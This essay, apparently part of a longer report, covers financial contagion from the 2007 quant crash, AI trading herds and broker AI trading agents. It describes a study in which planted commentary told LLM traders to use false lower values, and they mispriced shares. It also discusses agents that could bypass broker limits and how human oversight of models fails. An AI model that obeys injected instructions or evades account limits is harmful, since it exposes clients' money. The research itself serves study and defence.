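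A fund that started the week with $25 million of capital and $200 million of positions would have had less than $19 million of capital left on Thursday evening, and its leverage would have risen from 8 to 1 to nearly 11 to 1. Its lenders could then have demanded more collateral or withdrawn credit, so it might not have been able to hold its positions. Even a manager who only trimmed positions each evening to keep leverage at 8 to 1 would have lost 5.5% over the week instead of 1.7%.

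The first paper calls the cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous", which seems fair. On Wednesday evening nobody could be sure that a rebound was two days away, and a manager who overrode the risk limits to keep every position might have ruined the fund if the selling had lasted another week.

### A danger outside every firm's model

A firm that checked its model that week in August 2007 could have found nothing wrong with it. Its portfolio contained hundreds of shares, had little exposure to the general market, and had been steady for years. But other firms had studied the same price history, found the same profitable patterns, and often used the same commercial software to measure risk. Their portfolios were therefore similar, even though each was diversified across many shares.

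Khandani and Lo illustrate this with a deliberately senseless strategy. Suppose several large funds buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. If one fund has to close its positions quickly, all the others lose money, even if their code is sound.

An example with invented numbers shows how the losses can cause further losses. Twenty funds each have $100 million of capital and own $400 million of the same shares. The example leaves out short positions to keep the arithmetic simple. Each fund must keep its holdings to no more than four times its capital. Every $400 million of sales lowers the share price by 1%. An outside seller then sells $800 million of the shares.

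| Round | Seller | Amount sold | Resulting price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside seller | $800 million | 2.00% |
| 2 | The 20 funds | $480 million | 1.20% |
| 3 | The 20 funds | $265 million | 0.66% |
| 4 | The 20 funds | $139 million | 0.35% |
| 5 | The 20 funds | $71 million | 0.18% |

The first fall costs the funds a combined $160 million, leaving $1.84 billion of capital and $7.84 billion of shares. Their rule now allows only $7.36 billion of shares, so they sell $480 million, which lowers the price again. By the time the sales stop, the price has fallen by about 4.5% and the funds have lost 17% of their capital.

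The strength of the loop at the start is:

$$k = \frac{(L-1)\,H}{D}$$

*L* is the ratio of holdings to capital, and *H* is the total value of shares held under the rule. *D* measures how much selling the market can absorb. Here it is $40 billion, which is 100 times the amount of selling that moves the price by 1%. With all 20 funds, *k* is 0.6, so each 1% fall leads to sales that cause a further 0.6% fall.

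A manager testing one fund would naturally enter that fund's own $400 million for *H*, which makes *k* only 0.03. The manager would then predict a total price fall of 2.06% and a capital loss of about 8%, less than half the true loss. This error could occur even if the fund's leverage, holdings and estimated price impact were all correct, because the test leaves out the 19 other funds.

If the funds held the same $8 billion of shares with half as much capital, *k* would start at 1.4, and the second and third rounds would each be larger than the one before. The price would fall by about 14%, and the funds would lose nearly three quarters of their capital. In reality, buyers may enter earlier. Khandani and Lo estimate that traders who took the other side on 8 or 9 August 2007, and could hold their positions for five days, earned over 8% without extra leverage.

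Khandani and Lo changed their minds about how much managers could have seen at the time. In their first paper, they wrote that some industry insiders already knew what had happened. A year later, they thought that even people directly involved might not have been fully aware of the wider situation.

Public prices did contain hints. By the second paper's estimate, a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved prices as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. The ratio depends heavily on the form of the paper's equation, but trading had clearly become more expensive. A firm could also calculate the contrarian strategy's return every evening. A large loss on a quiet day would suggest that somebody was closing similar positions, but the firm wouldn't know how much they had left to sell.

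### Faster and more similar machines

In August 2007, people made many of the decisions to cut positions, and they made them over several days. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could make such an episode much faster. According to the summary of their VoxEU column, *AI financial crises*, AI may either amplify or calm financial stress, and stress that once took days or weeks to unfold could now take minutes or hours.

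Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, suggests that financial firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining one. After a modest shock, the profitable choice is usually to hold, or to buy from people who are selling too cheaply, so AI systems that identify this choice quickly will steady the market. When a shock threatens the firm's survival, the best choice is to sell before everyone else does, and AI systems that act on this quickly will make the crash worse. They can do so without communicating, because each can sell in response to price falls caused by the others.

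Similarity makes the second outcome more likely. Danielsson expects most firms to rely on the same few AI models and data suppliers, and considers people more varied and therefore more stabilising. August 2007 fits that last claim poorly, since many human managers made the same decision within about two days. They all had similar losses and similar lenders. Replacing them with AI might shorten the episode without making the decisions much more alike.

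Danielsson's point about supervisors is harder to answer. If a financial authority uses the same AI model as the firms it supervises, it may miss the same dangers and could easily mistake everyone's agreement for evidence that nothing is wrong. The supervisor has the best chance of adding up all the firms' holdings, but would then be no better placed to spot the danger than a manager inside one firm.

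*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) ranks the features of AI that could worsen a crisis. The report, from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system), places the difficulty of monitoring AI first, dependence on a few providers second, and similarity between models third, followed by excessive trust and speed. The ranking is a matter of judgement, but it places monitoring above similarity, which gets more attention.

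The report's proposals include labels for financial products that use AI, stronger circuit breakers, and changes to the capital and liquid assets that firms must hold. Clients could learn something about a fund from its label, but the fund's manager would still learn nothing about the other 19. Capital rules could address the loop directly, because less leverage means a smaller *k*, whether people or machines decide to sell.

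### Experiments with simulated traders

Researchers have begun to test these arguments by letting language models trade in artificial markets. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), which Lo also co-wrote, is one of the most detailed studies. The team first gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, then checked whether the remaining behaviour matched across models.

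It often did, and pairs of more capable models matched more closely. This matters because unrelated errors tend to cancel out in a crowd and shared errors don't. If *N* models have errors of variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average error is:

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

Adding models shrinks only the first term. In the experiment, one model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Averaging eight unrelated models would have cut the variance to about 0.003, but with this much correlation it stays above 0.011.

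Sharing a provider made no significant difference, so Ross and colleagues warn that buying models from different companies may not solve the problem. That conclusion needs more evidence, because seven models form only 21 pairs, and at most a handful of those pairs shared a provider, too few to rule out an effect.

The team then simulated a market in a single stock whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. They replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language-model traders, using one model family at a time. As the proportion of language-model traders rose, the price followed the true value more closely, because these traders agreed with each other and were right.

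Next, every trader received eight pieces of misleading commentary in every round, each containing a claim that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and an instruction to use a lower figure. When language models did all the trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% with mixed, harmless commentary to between 42% and 68% with the misleading commentary, depending on the model.

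The experiment is good evidence that a shared source of information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Each simulated market contained copies of a single model, which would behave alike at any level of capability, so the experiment did not test whether the growing resemblance between *different* models does damage. The commentary was also unusually forceful, and a real fund would have other assets, other news and perhaps a manager who doubted the commentary.

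Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a market that was already crashing. Without language-model traders, prices fell 9.2%, as much as in the American "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Adding 400 language-model traders that sold when prices fell deepened the fall to 17.3%, without anyone having to deceive them. Automatic halts and hard loss limits, both outside the language model, prevented the additional fall.

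Despite that result, some loss limits can make a market less safe. Khandani and Lo think that loss limits and rules for cutting leverage worsened the August 2007 losses by making more funds sell. A limit that closes a position adds to the cycle of losses and forced sales, whereas one that blocks further sales interrupts it.

Most of this work concerns traders, who may behave quite differently from the managers of long-term portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, should be more relevant to robo-advisers. It will put language models in charge of simulated portfolios and compare their allocations with those of rule-based managers under the same conditions. According to a project poster, the researchers will also examine whether the models amplify shocks under stress and which interventions change their behaviour. The June announcement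 of the project included no results.

### Why most robo-advisers don't fit the pattern

Small size alone is a poor reason to dismiss the risk from robo-advisers, though their share of about 2% of the American retail market is the usual reassurance. The hedge funds in the two categories that Khandani and Lo examined had a little over $160 billion at the start of 2007, roughly a quarter of what American robo-advisers managed in 2024. Those funds did so much damage to one another because they borrowed heavily, traded often and favoured the same shares.

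A better argument is that a typical robo-adviser doesn't borrow. With *L* equal to 1, the loop's strength is zero because a fall in prices never forces a sale to protect a lender. Clients may panic and withdraw, but lower prices alone don't cause the program to sell shares.

A fixed-mix program instead buys shares after they fall. In the earlier example of a 60/40 account, an 18.5% fall in shares led the program to buy about $440 of them for each $10,000 originally invested. If $700 billion of accounts followed that rule, they would buy roughly $31 billion of shares, though they might do so slowly, as services did in early 2020. The programs would probably all use similar rules, but here the similarity would help because they would be buying together in a falling market.

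Programs that target a level of risk, however, could cause repeated selling even without borrowing. Under the simplified value-at-risk rule in the Scalable Capital example, when estimated volatility doubles, the amount an account can hold in shares halves. If many large services used that rule, their sales could make prices more volatile, which would raise their volatility estimates and cause more sales. This could happen even if every account were perfectly diversified and stayed within its client's limit throughout.

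Wealthfront's 140/40 strategy, which does involve borrowing, resembles the 130/30 funds of 2007, which bought shares worth 130% of their capital and shorted shares worth 30%. Khandani and Lo list those funds among the ones that probably had to cut positions that August. The strategy is being rolled out slowly, so it is unlikely to move markets soon, but a manager who supervises it should test what happens when other funds with similar holdings sell first. That question hardly arises for an unleveraged account of index funds.

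## Experiments on people who supervise models

Betterment, Saxo and Jupiter all had staff who watched a program and could step in. Researchers have tested, mostly outside finance, how well such supervisors catch a model's mistakes. They often miss them, and when they overrule the model, they are wrong about half the time.

### Bainbridge's problem

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before robo-advisers existed. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, so a formerly expert operator may be a beginner again by the time of an emergency, which demands more skill than an ordinary day.

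Operators also need time to get a feel for what a process is doing. In manually run plants, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Someone who suddenly has to take over knows much less about the process.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

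Bainbridge's most serious objection is that firms automate a decision because a computer makes it better and faster than a person, and then ask a person to check it. The person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. This problem is smaller with a rule-based robo-adviser than with a learned model.

Betterment had never suspended trading before June 2016, so its staff learned how to run a long halt while clients' money was at stake. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the fewest chances to practise.

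### Following a model that is wrong

Evidence from medicine shows that even experts can defer to bad advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better on the misleading cases, with figures of 82.3% and 45.5%, but still got more than half of them wrong.

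People can also become more confident while making more mistakes. The Evidence-Based Investor describes experiments by Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton business school, in which people could consult an AI assistant whose answers were wrong about half the time. They accepted 73.2% of its wrong answers. Access to the assistant raised their confidence by 11.7 percentage points, so a supervisor's stated confidence would be a poor guide to whether they have checked a model's answers.

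The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. A trading system that lets staff approve a batch of orders with one click, but requires a written justification to reject it, could likewise make them less likely to reject bad orders.

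A model with a good record can be harder to supervise. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who trusted a high-performing AI too much did worse at screening CVs. Supervisors of a portfolio model that has worked smoothly for five years could become complacent in the same way.

People show the same weakness in investment tasks. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports an online experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two providers of a savings plan. One provider was always cheaper, so each choice had a correct answer, and participants earned more money for better choices. Some received advice from a chatbot or a human adviser, and the researchers had made this advice either correct or biased. The chatbot's advice helped considerably when it was correct and could strongly mislead people when it was biased. In *Are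 Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded from a laboratory study that investors do not necessarily recognise good advice.

Rates of over-reliance vary widely between tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the West Point military academy with the general public. It measured how often people gave up their own initial identification of an object to follow incorrect AI advice, and found rates of only 3.9% and 9.0% in its two samples. A firm therefore cannot use any single figure from these experiments to determine what share of faults its own staff would miss.

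### Whether a readable model helps

An obvious remedy is to show supervisors how the model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a regression model.

In their first experiment, the researchers divided 1,250 people into five groups. One group had no model. The other four saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the formula, which used either two or eight features. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high.

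People who had seen the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. But people who could see a formula corrected the inflated price less than those who saw only the prediction, even though the cause of the error was on their screens. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, produced the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price themselves before they encountered the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected the error about as well as everyone else. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned half of the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the error when they had no warning, but made no significant difference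 when they had one.

This is good evidence that displaying a model's workings is not enough, and it suggests two easy improvements. Before looking at the program's orders, a supervisor could write down roughly what it should be trading. The software could also warn the supervisor when its inputs are unusual, such as a market fall twice as large as any in the training data. This warning would work only for conditions that somebody has defined as unusual.

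Readability helped the people who examined the model in advance and had a reason to look for flaws, but it hindered people who were busy using it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues built their test around a flaw they found by reading the formula, which would overvalue bathrooms. Finding such a flaw in a neural network would have been much harder. A firm should probably examine its model for flaws mainly before a crisis.

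Written explanations may have little effect on how closely people follow AI advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products. Each then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise their choice. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final portfolios. Half of the participants also read a short rationale, which had no detectable effect. The recommendations came from 2024 models, and newer ones might be more persuasive, but that would help a supervisor only if the advice were right.

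### Rejecting a model that is right

People also reject good models. Choi and colleagues cite 2015 research by Dietvorst and others on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to rely less on an algorithm than on a person even when the algorithm performs better. This often happens after people see the algorithm make a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put their misleading apartments at the end of the test so that a glaring error would not turn people against the model earlier.

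A portfolio model regularly makes visible mistakes, because even excellent forecasts of returns are often wrong. In a crash, nearly every account loses money, and a supervisor may blame the model for losses that no sensible portfolio could have avoided.

Some investors are wary of AI before anything has gone wrong. In a study by Verdickt and Stradi, described in the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), 3,600 Americans responded less to stock market forecasts when AI was involved. People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its output, but according to Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?*, their interference may make it less effective.

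In the Korean experiment, 81% of people revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the AI's recommendation, typically about halfway. Compromising like this works badly as supervision. If a faulty price feed leads a model to recommend selling $10 million of shares, a manager who goes halfway still sells $5 million.

People were also poor judges of when they needed the advice. Those whose original portfolios were less efficient than the recommended one made larger changes, but did not end up significantly closer to the recommendation. When people wrongly believed their own portfolio was better than the recommended one, they directed less of their revision towards the recommendation.

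### Do overrides improve results?

Yang and colleagues ran the closest test with finance professionals, working with a large German savings bank in 2021. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. Its predictions were correct for 73% of loans outside the training data. Twenty-seven experienced bankers then each assessed ten loans, once alone and once after seeing the network's risk rating, and had the final say on whether to recommend investing. For each of two randomly chosen assessments, the bankers earned €10 if their recommendation was correct.

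The bankers' final recommendations matched the network's 70% of the time. The bankers were three percentage points less accurate than the network, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These figures imply that they disagreed with the network on about 81 of the 270 recommendations and were right in roughly 37 of those cases, about as often as if they had tossed a coin.

Not all of these disagreements were deliberate overrides, because the bankers saw the network's risk rating but not its recommendation. The bankers also had the same seven facts about each loan that the network used. A supervisor who has information missing from the model's inputs, such as that a data feed has failed, should do better.

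Yang and colleagues also passed the advice on to the bank's customers, who followed it more closely when they knew that a banker had been involved. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement increased people's emotional trust, with no sign that they expected better advice. The customers benefited because the advice was mostly good, but a robo-adviser that advertises human oversight may reassure its clients without making their money safer.

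There is less evidence from real portfolios. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) cites a study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman of an AI-powered investment adviser, in which more user intervention was associated with worse risk-adjusted performance. The users were investors, not the firm's staff, and people who intervene often might have done badly anyway. Still, the finding counts against the idea that human adjustments usually help.

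Professional advisers have their own biases. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* reports that 190 advisers who chose portfolios for ten fictional clients showed signs of projecting their own preferences onto the clients. Bianchi and Brière cite research showing that some advisers chase past returns and diversify poorly when they invest their own money. An adviser with those habits may well make a diversified portfolio worse by overriding it.

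### Professionals in March 2020

The 2020 crash let Huber, Huber and Kirchler study how real market stress affects professional judgement. For *Market Shocks and Professionals' Investment Behavior* (2020), they ran an investment experiment with 202 finance professionals in December 2019. They repeated it with 113 others between 16 and 31 March 2020, when a widely watched measure of expected American share volatility had just reached a record high.

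Participants saw a series of price or return charts for a risky share, based on historical data, and decided what percentage of their money to invest in it. The task was the same in December and March. The professionals invested 77% on average in December and 68% in March, a relative fall of 12%. Students, who had less exposure to the market, invested 57% in December and 56% in March.

The researchers concluded that the professionals had become less willing to take risks. The professionals' forecasts for the share were the same in both months, and they rated it as slightly less risky in March, presumably because it seemed safe compared with the real market. A firm would find this change hard to detect, because a manager's forecasts could still look sensible after their decisions had become more cautious.

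The two groups were different people, although similar in age, sex and education. Adjusting for personal characteristics shrinks the gap to about seven percentage points. Huber and colleagues also cite a study by Angrisani and others that found no change in risk-taking among professional traders between 2019 and April 2020. The effect is plausible, but one experiment does not establish how traders generally behave in a crash, especially when another study found otherwise.

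The effect is also smaller than "panic" suggests. If a manager cut a 60% share allocation by 12%, it would fall to about 53%. Missing an 18% rebound on those seven points would cost the account about 1.3%. Scalable Capital's program automatically cut risk more drastically than that in the same month.

### Two opposite errors

A supervisor can fail to stop a faulty decision or can override a sound one. How much each error matters depends partly on how often the model is wrong. In an invented example, 1% of a model's decisions are faulty in a calm market, and its manager stops half of those but overrides 5% of the sound ones. In a crisis, 20% of the decisions are faulty. A steady manager keeps the same rates, while a nervous one stops 60% of the faulty decisions but also overrides 30% of the sound ones.

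| Per 1,000 decisions | Calm market | Crisis, steady manager | Crisis, nervous manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions stopped | 5 | 100 | 120 |
| Faulty decisions missed | 5 | 100 | 80 |
| Sound decisions overridden | about 50 | 40 | 240 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 9% | 71% | 33% |

A firm that reviewed this manager's overrides in calm years would find that nine in ten were mistakes, and might take away the manager's power to intervene. But the same judgement would be valuable in a crisis if the manager stayed steady, so the firm can learn little about the value of overrides in a crash from their poor record in ordinary conditions.

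The experiments suggest that missing a fault is the more likely error under stress. Misleading advice caused large drops in accuracy even among experienced radiologists, whereas the change in professionals' risk-taking in March 2020 was modest and disputed. Checking an order also takes effort, and staff have little to spare when markets are falling.

This judgement is tentative because time pressure has no consistent effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites one study in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less.

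A manager is more likely to intervene wrongly when a sound model is visibly losing money. The losses can look like errors, and the evidence from March 2020 suggests that a professional would lean towards selling. A manager in that position should be more wary of an urge to cut risk than of an urge to check the data.

In *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!* (2010), Andrew Lo and Mark Mueller argue that a manager should know the conditions in which a model is valid. This is a more useful test than whether the manager believes in the model. Outside those conditions, the manager can try to understand the model better or limit the damage it might do. The manager can limit the damage, for instance by capping the size of the model's trades, without being able to forecast the market better than the model.

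### From the laboratory to a trading desk

Most of these experiments probably understate how hard it is to stay alert. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their suggestions wrong, and about half of the answers in the Wharton study were faulty, whereas a supervisor at a robo-adviser might see no serious fault for years. The experiments were also too short to measure the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge, as the one with Huber's professionals typically took about 20 minutes.

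In other ways, a trading desk should do better. Its staff know the market, can consult colleagues and have alarms that compare orders with limits. They also have far more at stake than the $2.50 each participant earned in the first apartment experiment. They can halt trading while they investigate, whereas most participants had to give an answer. But the radiologists were experts too, and the alarms help only with faults somebody anticipated.

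The experiments apply best to a supervisor who reviews a model's proposed trades one at a time, as the reviewers at Jupiter do. They apply less well to someone who watches totals for more than a million accounts, because that person's main difficulty may be noticing that there is anything to review. A firm could learn more by planting harmless faults in a simulation of its own system and counting how many its staff catch.

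## AI agents that trade in client accounts

In 2026 several brokers began letting private clients hand their trading to AI agents. The client writes instructions in ordinary English, an outside company supplies the language model, and the broker executes the trades. Supervising a model is already hard for a banker or a radiologist who sits in front of it, and a client who has to catch an agent's mistake may be at work or asleep when the agent places the order.

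### What the brokers opened

Robinhood opened its agentic trading service on 27 May 2026 to clients who already used an AI agent such as Claude or ChatGPT. Clients connect their agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to other software. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, the agent can then fetch prices, simulate an order to check for warnings, and place or cancel real orders. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says the agent can read the details of all the client's Robinhood accounts but can trade in only one, using money the client has moved there. The first version handled only shares. Robinhood later added options and cryptocurrency, as Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* reports, and rivals such as Webull, Public.com and eToro offer related services.

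On 29 September Robinhood announced agents inside its own app, so clients no longer had to bring their own. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user named an agent and chose one of three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Robinhood (2026) also promised "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, around the clock if the client wishes.

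Interactive Brokers began more cautiously. Its first version, in June, let Claude draft trades, but the client had to approve each one, as Chmiel (2026) reported in *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*. On 21 October, the company dropped that requirement for eligible clients with a service called Autonomous Trading. British clients cannot currently sign up for it, according to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, and still review every order.

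| | Robinhood's in-app agents | Interactive Brokers' Autonomous Trading |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 29 September 2026 | 21 October 2026 |
| Approval of each order | On by default, but the client can switch it off | Not required once the client qualifies |
| How a client qualifies | Opens a dedicated account in the app | Approves at least 10 trades over two weeks |
| Money the agent can use | Funds in the dedicated account | Cash moved into a separate partition |
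| Language model | One from Robinhood's menu | A supported AI platform that the client connects |

The sums are still small. By late September, over 150,000 Robinhood clients had opened accounts for agents. In October the company said these accounts held more than $250 million, according to 金融界, out of nearly $400 billion on the platform. That is about 0.06% of the total and roughly $1,700 an account, or less if clients opened many more accounts in October. Robinhood also says agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts describes these uses as transactions, but they also include actions such as looking up a share price, so there are presumably far fewer trades.

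### Approving each order

Suppose a robo-adviser's agents propose 100,000 orders on the morning of a crash, and staff must approve every one. At 30 seconds an order, ten reviewers would need about 83 hours, or nearly 13 trading days. Reviewing them all within an hour would take more than 830 reviewers.

The firm could instead set limits in advance and have staff review only the orders that exceed them. If 1% of the orders exceed the limits, ten reviewers need 50 minutes. But limits that suit a calm market will catch far more orders in a crash, when the limits matter most. If 20% exceed them, the reviewers need almost 17 hours, and the firm will be tempted to loosen the limits.

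The brokers avoid this queue because each client approves only their own orders, which might take half a minute, but the client has to be available. Prices can move a long way in two hours on a turbulent day, as in the Betterment example, so a client who checks their phone at lunchtime may approve a sale that the agent proposed at quite a different price. A limit price would prevent a sale far below the expected price, but the order might never go through.

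Approval can also become a habit. A client who has approved 50 sensible trades has little reason to read the next one carefully, or to keep the approval setting on. In The Daily Upside's *Robinhood's New AI Trader Is Raising Red Flags for Advisors*, financial adviser Robert Persichitte says the service makes investors feel they have researched and understood their investments when they may not have. His worry seems reasonable given the Wharton experiments in the previous section, in which an unreliable AI assistant raised people's confidence.

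Matt Chancey, another adviser, pointed out that Robinhood makes money when it executes trades, so it could earn more if clients did not have to approve each one. The company nevertheless leaves approval on by default in its own app. The protection this gives depends on how many clients keep it on, which Robinhood has not published.

Interactive Brokers' requirement of ten approved trades gives clients some practice, but ten is a small sample. If one proposal in 100 is faulty, a client has less than a 10% chance of seeing a faulty one among the ten. Clients also learn little from two quiet weeks about what the agent will do in a crash. The company plans to let clients take an eligibility test instead, which could teach them more if it included a simulated crash.

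### Setting limits in advance

Trading limits restrict an AI agent even when nobody is monitoring it. Interactive Brokers explains in *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* that an agent can use only the cash in its partition and cannot borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. A client who puts $2,000 in the partition should therefore lose no more than about $2,000, however badly the agent trades.

A limit on the total does little to slow the losses. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covered employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, let them create automated tasks that ran as often as every minute. The terms for customers may differ, but the technology can run tasks that often.

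In an extreme case, an agent could misread an instruction and switch the whole $2,000 between two funds once a minute throughout the 390-minute trading day. With the normal spread from the Betterment example, 2 cents on a $100 share, each switch costs 0.02%, and the account loses about 7.5% by the close. With the crisis spread of $1, each switch costs 1%, and the account loses half its value in 69 minutes.

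Robinhood's clients can limit how much an agent trades at a time, which would slow losses from rapid switching between investments. A limit on the number of trades per day would contain those losses better. Settlement rules also restrict this switching in accounts that cannot borrow, and Interactive Brokers deliberately slows orders submitted by an AI.

A client who notices losses can disconnect the agent, but that may not stop all its trades. Interactive Brokers warns that withdrawing an AI's access does not automatically cancel pending or partly completed orders. Under Robinhood's employee terms, pausing the agent likewise would not cancel orders it had already submitted. The client has to find and cancel those orders separately, which is easy to forget in a panic, so a proper kill switch would both disconnect the agent and cancel its open orders.

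Interactive Brokers also warns clients that linking an AI provider, "including browser-based and similar agents", gives it full control of the account without limits. This warning is hard to reconcile with the partition, unless the company means agents that use its ordinary website as a client would. If so, the limits apply only to agents that use the official connection. An agent using the website could bypass them, and the broker might struggle to tell it from a human client.

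### Instructions that nobody can compute in advance

Interactive Brokers offers its clients sample instructions that vary widely in how predictable their results are. One reads, "Close any stock position that falls 15% below my cost basis." A client who paid $100 a share knows that the agent should sell at $85. An ordinary program could follow this rule, and using a language model adds little except the risk of misreading it.

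In another example, the agent manages a list of the top ten AI-themed stocks and refreshes it weekly. The model has to decide which companies count as AI-themed and how to rank them. If the agent trades on that list, the client cannot predict what it will buy, or whether it will drop a company after one bad headline. With a rule-based robo-adviser, somebody would have to settle these questions when writing the rule, whereas a client using an agent can leave them open, perhaps without noticing.

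An agent's trades can also depend on what it reads. Robinhood offers add-on data services for its agents, including one that tracks stories about shares on social media. Such a service might alert the agent to a real problem early, or feed it a false rumour. In simulated markets run by Ross and colleagues, language-model traders could badly misprice a share when all their commentary leaned the same way. To predict an agent's trades in a crash, a manager would need to know both how the market would move and what people would write about those movements.

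AI agents given the same instructions and news may make different trades. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, run an AI Consortium whose members come from banks, technology companies and universities. At its February 2026 meeting, some members asked whether AI-driven markets posed any risks that ordinary algorithmic trading did not. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record the reply that AI operates at a different scale and introduces non-determinism, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different outputs.

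AI agents are much harder to test than fixed programs because they can respond differently to the same input, whereas one test shows what a fixed program does with it. Suppose an agent misreads a particular instruction once in every 200 runs on average. A tester who ran it 100 times would have a 61% chance of missing the fault, and would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If 150,000 clients each used the instruction once a day, the fault would occur about 750 times daily.

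An agent's trades can also depend on its memory. The test version of Robinhood's agent kept a record of the user's holdings and earlier conversations, which influenced its later actions. Two clients could therefore give the same instruction on the same morning and get different trades. Employees could ask the agent to display and correct this record, but few people would think to check it before blaming the model.

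### A model that belongs to somebody else

Two Sigma could have detected the changes to its models by comparing their parameters with an approved copy. A broker that rents a language model from another company usually cannot do this, because the parameters stay on the supplier's computers. According to its employee terms, Robinhood does not own, develop or train the model behind its agent.

Members of the AI Consortium were concerned about the same dependence among financial firms. They noted that firms may have little control over suppliers' updates, which often arrive at short notice, and may know little about how a model works or how its performance has changed. Members thought smaller firms were more willing to rely on outside products and less able to build expertise quickly, so these firms may be more exposed.

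A firm can at least test a rented model from outside. It could write a few hundred market scenarios, record the trades the model proposes when the firm approves it, and run the same scenarios again each morning. If the model used to sell 5% of a portfolio after a certain headline and now sells 30%, the firm should investigate before the market opens. Because the answers vary by chance, the firm would have to run each scenario several times and compare the averages. These tests would catch a large change in behaviour in the scenarios they cover, but they could miss one that appeared only in an unfamiliar crisis.

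The model's supplier can change too. Robinhood's employees tested an agent that ran on a single Anthropic model, while the version in the September demonstration offered three models from two companies. A client may also switch models to save money, because Robinhood planned to charge for most models but offer OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna free until the end of 2026. A strategy that gave sensible results on one model would need new tests on another, even if the client had not changed the instructions.

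An outage is a simpler failure but could be just as harmful. If a client relies on an agent to sell any share that falls 15%, and the supplier's service fails during a crash, nothing is monitoring the price. A stop order, which the broker triggers at a set price, is safer because it needs no language model once it is in place. Interactive Brokers lets agents place stop orders, but only ones that expire at the end of the day. The agent must enter them again each morning, so an outage when the market opens would leave the client unprotected.

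### Actions are easier to check than reasons

An agent can give a client a fluent explanation of why it sold something, but as the earlier section on BlackRock explained, such explanations are unreliable evidence of what drove the decision. One member of the AI Consortium was more hopeful, suggesting that tracking a language model's reasoning could help developers assess how its decisions evolved. Stated reasoning may well give developers leads to investigate, but a client who treats it as proof could correct the wrong fault.

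The record of what an agent did is more dependable than the reason it gives. Robinhood (2026) told clients at the May launch that if a trade looked wrong, its support staff could review what the client had asked for and what the agent had done. This record can sometimes disprove a stated reason. For example, an agent's claim that it sold because the price had dropped is false if it had no price data before placing the order. If it did have the price, the claim might be true, but the agent could still have acted on something else it had read.

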